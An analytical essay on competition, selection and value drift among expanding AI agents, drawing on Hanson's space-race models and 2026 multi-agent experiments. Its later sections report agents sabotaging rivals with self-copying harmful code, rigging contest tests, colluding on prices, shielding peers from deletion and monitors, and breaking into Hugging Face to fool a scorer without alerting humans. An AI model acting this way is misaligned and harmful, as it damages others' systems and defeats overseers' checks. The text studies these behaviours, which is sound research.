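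| A strong AI robs the weak and grows stronger as it goes | The goals, through every increase in strength | The AI can grow stronger only by creating or becoming something with other goals |
| A paperclip maker stays weak for fear of what it would build | Nothing that ties the stronger AI to the maker's goals | The AI can improve and keep its goals |
| An AI avoids copying itself because copies would compete | A self-indexed goal that refers to a single copy | The goal is impersonal, or "I" covers every copy |
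| A patient AI taxes people instead of taking everything | The goals and control of the income, for long enough to collect it | The AI expects its goals to change soon |
| The risk of destruction deters an attacker | The attacker's attachment to its own system or role | Copies elsewhere would carry on its work |
| An AI confronts people to avoid shutdown | The goals after the confrontation, and a need for this particular system to pursue them | Another system would pursue the same goals anyway |
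| A bargain keeps the peace | Each side's willingness to keep it, including in its successors | A successor does not consider itself bound |
| An AI with a wide sense of self spares people | The wide self, together with concern for what each person wants | The AI treats people as replaceable parts of itself |

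## Whether expanding agents spread even if expansion does not serve them

An agent can have good reason not to expand and still end up surrounded by agents that expand. A computer worm has no goals, so it gains nothing by spreading, yet the worms that copy themselves fastest occupy the most machines. An agent has an incentive to expand if it would gain by its own standards, but selection can leave the resources with agents that expand without any such gain. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) applies this distinction to a race to settle space. A settler may be happy to lose because winning would require giving up too much, but the settlers found farther out will still tend to be the faster ones.

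### Two rates of growth

Suppose 100 agents start with equal holdings that earn 5% a year, and all of them want paperclips. Ninety-nine spend three-fifths of their income on paperclips and reinvest the rest, so their holdings grow by 2% a year. The other reinvests everything out of habit, perhaps because of an accident of training, so its holdings grow by 5% a year. Its share of the total rises from 1% to about 15% after 100 years, half after 160 and 98% after 300. But it never makes a paperclip, so it gains nothing by the standard of its own goal.

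No agent in this example takes anything from another, because the total keeps growing. If the total were fixed and the relative growth rates stayed the same, the final shares would be the same, but the 99 paperclip makers' combined holdings would shrink to less than 2% of the total. The expander could get the rest only by buying or seizing it.

Hanson's analysis requires enough variety among agents, enough generations, and successors that resemble their predecessors. For expanders to spread, the only trait their successors have to inherit is the disposition to expand. An agent benefits from expansion, however, only if its goals also survive in whatever controls the resources later. A lineage that changed its final goal with every update could still take over most of the world, although none of its members would have achieved what the first one wanted.

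Growth rates may also change as expanders become common. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, observes that plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. One reason is that rivals gain by specialising against a species that does well. Suppose an expander would grow at 5% and others grow at 2%, but the expander loses one percentage point of growth for every tenth of the total it holds because others learn to defend against it. When it holds 30%, its growth falls to 2% and its share stops rising.

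### The race for empty space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what selection would do to a civilisation spreading between the stars. Colonists travel in "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up a colony there and launch more seeds. The expected number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

G = R/(C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has available for seeds, C is the amount needed to make each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer raises R, and sending seeds farther raises A.

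At the leading edge, the winning strategy is to cover ground as fast as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. Suppose ten seeds from each colony survive and a colony's resources double every ten years. A colony that sent out its seeds 33 years earlier would have a tenth of the resources and one surviving seed, and its descendants would pull ahead of the others. Faster lineages keep overtaking slower ones until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives. Each colony at the edge then grows enormously and puts the resources it gains into seeds, nearly all of which die.

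Colonists who fall behind want to catch up, so they too convert whatever supports rapid growth into more seeds. They use up the resources that give a quick return and leave those that take a long time to exploit, perhaps including most of a star's light and mass. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. He offers it partly to explain why astronomers see so much matter that no civilisation appears to have used.

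The 2008 version considers who would hold the region after the frontier had passed. A fast lineage can occasionally leave a few settlers behind without slowing much, and these could soon fill the abandoned oases around them. The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind and has little influence on what those settlers want. Most of the settled territory could therefore belong to agents that descend from fast lineages but have fairly arbitrary goals and no great urge to expand.

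Colonists in Hanson's model could keep the territory they settled because he assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. The model therefore describes a rush into unclaimed territory, and it gives no reason to expect agents that take territory from others to do well. Selection among programs on a computer network could work quite differently because almost every machine has an owner. A program that copies itself faster than its rivals will usually do so by taking machines without permission.

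The result also assumes that colonies are free to act on differing values and that each oasis belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson thinks property rights in empty oases would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model further assumes that technology has stopped improving and that colonies gain little by developing neighbouring oases together. A strong central government could prevent the race by holding every colonist to one standard personality, but it would have to start early, while the home economy is still growing fast enough for a later, richer expedition to overtake a breakaway group. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that all the model's assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

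Selection also has more effect over more generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas settlement by long-range probes would involve few. If one type leaves 1% more descendants per generation than another, the ratio of its numbers to the other's grows by about 5% in five generations and about 21,000-fold in a thousand.

### Expanding now and spending later

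A paperclip maker that foresees all this can keep up by reinvesting everything, as the habitual expander does, and making its paperclips later. If all 99 had done so in the first example, they would still hold 99% of the total after 300 years. In space, an instruction to eventually make paperclips would add almost nothing to a seed that already carries the plans for an entire industry. The race also ends, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. Once a patient agent has gone as far as it can, it loses nothing by turning to its real goal. On this view, competition determines how agents behave during the race but not how they later use the resources they gained.

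A patient agent can't perfectly copy a rival that wants nothing but expansion. Such a rival will burn an entire star system to reach the next one slightly sooner. Suppose that burning a system raises an agent's chance of winning everything ahead by ten percentage points. If 20 equally good systems lie ahead, an agent that burns one gains two on average, so the patient agent burns it as well. If only five remain, the average gain is half a system, so the patient agent stops burning systems and the pure expander takes more than its share of what is left. The patient agent can't solve this by bargaining, because a rival that values expansion for its own sake would give up what it wants by agreeing to slow down, whereas two agents that both have plans for the resources would gain from such an agreement.

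A patient agent that lost part of the last stretch would still have a great deal. Changes in its own goals while it waits are a greater threat, because the system that finally uses the resources will be a distant successor of the one that gathered them. To make sure the successor still wants paperclips, a patient agent has to test each upgrade, reject those it can't test, and hesitate before sending copies where it can't watch them. An agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip these precautions and grow faster.

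Let d be the total fraction by which a patient agent falls behind a careless expander each year, because it spends on checks or because some of its successors stop sharing its goals. After t years, the ratio of the patient agent's holdings to the expander's is about e^(−dt) times what it was at the start.

| Yearly loss (d) | After 300 years | After 3,000 years | After 30,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
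| 0.1% | 74% | 5% | Practically nothing |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

Much of the disagreement about whether competition will keep shaping agents' values is about the size of d and the length of the race. Those who think it will stop have to show that checking successors will take so few resources and be so reliable that the loss stays tiny until the race is over. Those who think it will continue have to show that the loss stays large enough to matter, even for agents that are far better at such checks than anyone is now.

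Computers can already copy files and correct stray errors almost perfectly, so an agent can keep its goal in exact copies of itself with little difficulty. Keeping the goal through an upgrade is harder because the new system is supposed to differ from the old one, and the agent cannot simply copy a learned goal into it. An agent that refused all upgrades would keep its goal but fall behind rivals that accepted them.

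Hanson's assumption of fixed technology weakens the pessimists' case. If no better design exists, a patient agent can send out exact copies of itself and give up nothing. The danger to its goals is greatest earlier, while designs are still improving quickly and an agent that stops to check each new one may miss several rounds of growth.

Carelessness about successors can also slow a lineage's spread. If the successors vary too much, many will lose the disposition to expand along with everything else. Selection might therefore favour agents that take enough care to keep their successors expanding, but not enough to preserve a particular final goal.

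### Whether a single agent could stay united

An agent with no significant rivals, which Bostrom calls a singleton, seems to escape selection. Wolf Tivy's 2023 Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that it would break up from within. Tivy's first reason is that an agent's success changes the world until the agent's old concepts no longer fit. Americans valued liberty in the 18th century, and Tivy thinks the idea has since become ambiguous, futile or harmful, partly through its own success. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer might invent a material that holds paper together without being a clip, and its parts might disagree about whether to make it.

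Tivy also expects a singleton to need semi-independent branches. Some questions, such as whether to build with heavy industry or with self-replicating machines, may be answerable only by building both on a large scale. Each programme would need land and resources, and would have reason to resist the other. Armies, intelligence agencies and powerful cities develop their own politics in a similar way, even when they agree about ultimate values. Outside enemies usually force such factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none. Tivy expects the branches to compete and occasionally fight, and war would destroy any values that did not help a branch win.

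Tivy's third argument is mathematical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, spent years looking for AI designs that could prove their own successors and copies trustworthy. Tivy links their failure to results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself.

This argument seems the weakest, because an agent doesn't need proof before it acts. A singleton that was 99.999% sure of each new branch could still stay united for a very long time. The comparison with human institutions is also doubtful, because copies that share an impersonal goal lack the personal ambitions of generals and officials. Tivy has to show that branches would acquire separate final goals, or that disagreements about method alone would lead to war.

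Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power might prevent this. The power would write a constitution, train an AI to uphold it, and give that AI control over the military and the police. It would store copies of the AI in several places in case one was destroyed. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution. The rulers could also be immortal and design their successors, which would remove two of the usual reasons values change between generations.

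A majority vote among copies can be a powerful check. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority will go wrong only about once in 100,000 times. But identical copies are likely to make identical mistakes. If all five misunderstand the same new situation, their vote is no safer than one copy's judgment.

The checks also work less well against shifting concepts than against corrupted copies. Reloading the original agent recovers exactly what it thought about paperclips, but it may have no sensible opinion about a material invented later. It could still settle the dispute with an arbitrary ruling if every branch accepted it, since unity requires only that the branches agree. The problem would also fade once there was nothing left to invent, which Forethought expects would end upheavals from new technology.

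Millidge argues that empires have stayed small because rulers have to rely on others. A pharaoh who sends out a general risks creating a rival, while an AI could send a copy of its own mind and stay in constant contact with it. But messages between stars take years, so the AI would have to rely on successors that mostly thought for themselves. The faster these diverged, the smaller any agent with coherent values would have to be. Even an agent within that limit would still face what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which parts of it begin to reproduce for their own sake.

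Selection then resumes among the copies inside the singleton. Suppose one copy in a million turns into an expander, with the growth rates of the first example. If nobody stops it, its descendants will make up half the total in a little under 480 years. After a century they would still be fewer than 20 in a million, so a singleton confined to one solar system would have plenty of time to find them. A centre 50,000 light years away could not respond in time, so other copies nearby would have to catch the expanders, and the centre could not know for tens of thousands of years whether those copies had stayed loyal.

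Forethought argues that control could last even without a singleton, because countries could bind themselves through treaties that AIs enforce, or hold stable shares of power if defence were much easier than attack. In the blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that similar claims by the philosopher William MacAskill require a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere. Hanson doubts that any AI will pull far enough ahead of the rest to do this. Even if one did, Hanson expects it to meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years and have to compete again.

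Those who expect a singleton to last need to show that its checks would work on successors more capable than the checkers, that copies would not all fail together, and that rebels could not outrun news of their rebellion. Tivy needs to show that divisions would grow faster than a determined agent could repair them. The history of human governments cannot establish this for minds that can copy and inspect themselves. A cautious singleton could stay united by expanding only as far as it trusted its successors, but this would leave everything farther out open to agents that did not care what their successors wanted.

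## What AI agents have done when they compete for shared resources

In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents to play Gathering, a game in which each player collects apples and can fire a beam that briefly removes the other from play. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. Firing itself earned no reward, but removing a rival helped an agent collect apples, much as blocking a corridor helped the AI in Harris and simonsdsuo's maze.

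The Gathering agents learned their behavior only by playing the game. Agents built on large language models also have habits from human writing and from their developers' training, and they follow instructions in ordinary language. This makes it much harder to predict what they will do from a game's rewards.

### Three programmers and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of the same Claude model each received a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and an instruction to rewrite the same Python program, but each had a different target language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the experiment was run 120 times with each model.

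All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and planted self-copying harmful code, which they sometimes disguised as a rival's.

The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

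| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by a lockout that later gave way to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some cases after a lockout |

A run that began with a lockout and ended in agreement counts as a truce, so the figure for Mythos 5 can include runs in which it used force. Anthropic says that its Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and that more capable models can use force sooner. In one run, Mythos Preview noticed that it could cut off its rivals' access. It called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless war that would leave the program unusable. When any agent can easily shut out the rest,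 p is high and C is low for whichever moves first.

Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two conceded. Fearon suggested drawing lots for a prize that nobody can divide. A contest can also decide who gets the prize, but the sides may then compete over the rules, as the Rust agent did.

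The losers gave up what their users had asked for, although they could have kept fighting. An agent that wanted only a program in its own language would have had little reason to give up. The losers probably also gave some weight to their colleagues' work or to what the server's owners would want. Such concerns raise C in the inequality, as Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks do. They also raise T, because a settlement protects work that the agent values.

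The three agents had the same weights and much the same character, but they fought because their instructions differed. This is relevant to k because a server that one instance captures may later pass to another with conflicting instructions. People who run many copies of one model cannot assume that the copies will cooperate.

The fight also came from the tasks, which the researchers had designed to conflict. If all three agents had been told to use Rust, they would have had no reason to fight over the language. Anthropic does not report that any agent sought control of the server for its own sake or tried to take over others. Taking control of a machine to finish a job is a small case of instrumental convergence, but the experiment shows how agents behave once they are in conflict and does not measure a general drive to gather resources.

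### Taking more than a share

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without attacking anyone. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This resembles the Tullock contest, except that sending an extra request took an agent almost no effort. The agents had little reason to stop because everyone shared the congestion, which kept C low for each agent even though it was enormous for the group.

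The agents also failed to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced everyone's rewards. Anthropic attributes this and several similar failures to how little its agents vary. Instances of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they make the same mistake together. Similarity should make cooperation easier, because an agent that expects the others to defect whenever it does has a good reason to cooperate, but the agents in this game either missed that argument or did not act on it.

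The same company's agents cooperated very well when setting prices. Three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. They avoided a costly price war at their customers' expense, so people may not benefit when agents avoid conflict with each other.

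In a further experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the shared program because they often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer clashes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This resembles the possession rule that keeps animals from fighting over territory, and it is easy to follow when anyone can start a new file. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did fight in the experiment with three programmers, who had only one program to share.

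### Scarcity without an assigned goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a simulated world and gave them no goal. The world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, adapted from Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gained 50 by reaching an energy source, and died when its energy ran out. It could see only nearby cells. It could send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

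In a test of scarcity, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. Eight models took the test, first with the standard instructions and then with one added sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
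| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the standard instructions. One agent that chose to attack sent its neighbour an apology first.

Every attack rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the published averages and spreads fit six trials per model. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the standard instructions. These results count against Masumori and Ikegami's further conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

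The set-up favoured attack on almost every term of the inequality. The instructions mentioned no penalty for attacking and no chance of failure, so L looked like zero and p looked close to 1. Neither agent could produce energy, so trade offered little and T was small. G was also small, though, because another 20 units would keep an agent alive for at most 20 more steps unless it found a source. Five of the eight models still never attacked. Their training seems to have given them a reluctance to kill, or a habit of helping, that outweighed the gain. The other three attacked in a test that encouraged it rather openly, by listing killing among an agent's possible actions and giving the agent nothing else to achieve.

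Masumori and Ikegami see "genuine survival instincts" in these results. Their other main evidence is a test in which they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. An instinct could explain the drop, but GPT-4o may also have held back because the instructions warned that touching the poison would soon kill it, and a dead agent cannot bring back treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

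### Models that protect other models

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* describes a 2026 study at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which agents used various tactics to save other AI systems from deletion. Nobody had told them to, and doing so sometimes conflicted with their tasks.

Critics questioned what this meant. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised that models trained on human writing would imitate human protectiveness. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it safer to conclude that models "are just doing weird things" that researchers should understand better. Others suspected that the models had recognised they were being tested. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that the team had never claimed the models had a motive to protect their peers.

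The result is evidence against the idea that models treat one another as rivals by default. But it does not contradict the turf war, because the models were not competing for anything scarce with those they saved. Protectiveness could even make seizure easier. Dawn Song, the study's lead author, worries about companies that use one AI to monitor another, because a monitor that protects its peers will not report them. An agent that expected this protection would face a smaller chance of punishment, and so a smaller L.

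### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specific weakness in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some were probably impossible.

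OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the report with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the three about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought.

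Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they came to believe from it that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR had AI tools label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

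| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around in case something proved useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

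The tools judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records, though METR did not check these labels closely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson says the agents were trying to get the answers to the tests. In both accounts the agents wanted a passing score, but METR's is probably more accurate because it draws on the agents' own reasoning and because many of them already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

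The agents could have succeeded without the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag and would have accepted the flags they already had. The true value of G was zero, but the agents attacked because they believed it was large. Since an agent decides by its own estimates, better information about the test might have prevented the attack more easily than any threat.

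### Resources for the task or for later

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closest to showing the general drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to pursue access and credentials that might help the whole group. One agent observed that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack had no clear idea what it would find, but it had a large budget left and thought it could help others.

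Other evidence suggests that the agents gathered resources only to pass the tests, even when they saved them for later use. An agent that directed much of the group's work sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test programs. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards. OpenAI's technical report calls the attack a byproduct of trying to solve the tests, and METR describes no agent that was saving resources for any other purpose.

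On July 19, agents built on a different model regained control of one of OpenAI's internal services by using material that the earlier agents had left behind. Anderson describes separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Mythos 5 used accounts that other agents had created. Short-lived agents can therefore pass territory on to later ones without intending to, and nobody has shown that the earlier agents did intend it.

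The agents cooperated on a much larger scale than the three programmers did, although both groups were made up largely of copies of one model. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single model, and so were all three programmers in each trio. A way to fool the scorer would help every agent, and one agent could pass without preventing another from passing, whereas the programmers' program could end up in only one language. OpenAI had also trained the agents' model to collaborate, which may have mattered as much as this difference in stakes.

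When the agents at Hugging Face did share something scarce, they sometimes quarrelled. One complained that another's jobs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. They also developed rules of ownership. METR describes a case in which a shared file vanished while the agent responsible for it was silent. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown for objections, received none and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. Meanwhile, the same group was breaking into another company's computers, so respect for property within a group of agents is weak evidence that they will respect the property of outsiders.

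Anderson expects later groups to have more ambitious goals. Agents with ambitious goals need more resources, so they are more likely to get stuck alone and look for allies. Ambitious goals may also spread better within a group, and efforts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent ones. After OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board, the agents built another. Anderson concedes that the evidence is mixed, because this group kept to its modest aim. Anderson's argument also doesn't explain why these agents got stuck. Their goals were no more ambitious than other agents' goals, but their tasks were very hard or impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

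### What they had to lose

Some agents had already seen a flag that the group had produced by cheating. They assumed that the scorer would fail them for it and called themselves "poisoned". Other agents recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the poisoned agents' chances, reasoning that they had nothing left to lose. One poisoned agent agreed even though it still had a very large budget, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Grafen's animals without territories similarly take risks because their L is small. But the agents took the risk mainly to help others, so their G also included what the group would gain.

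An agent that thought it still had a good chance of passing made the opposite decision and dropped a plan to interfere with the scoring process. It had estimated that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk to its own task might exceed 20%. This comparison is close to the one in the inequality, and it suggests that a credible threat to an agent's own task can deter the agent.

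METR found that the agents often thought about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about being noticed by humans. Many knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part on ethical grounds, and the group gave up a plan to email a dataset's owner after one agent objected. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the records found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

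The agents' scruples raised C, but usually too little to change the decision. The amount seems to depend heavily on training and instructions. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to break into outside systems during these tests could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. In a simulated business competition that Anderson describes, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

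The agents also had a poor alternative to cheating, because an honest agent with an impossible task could expect only to fail. T was therefore close to zero. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would raise T. Asking for clarification would also have helped the three programmers, because the people who gave them conflicting instructions could have resolved the conflict by choosing a language.
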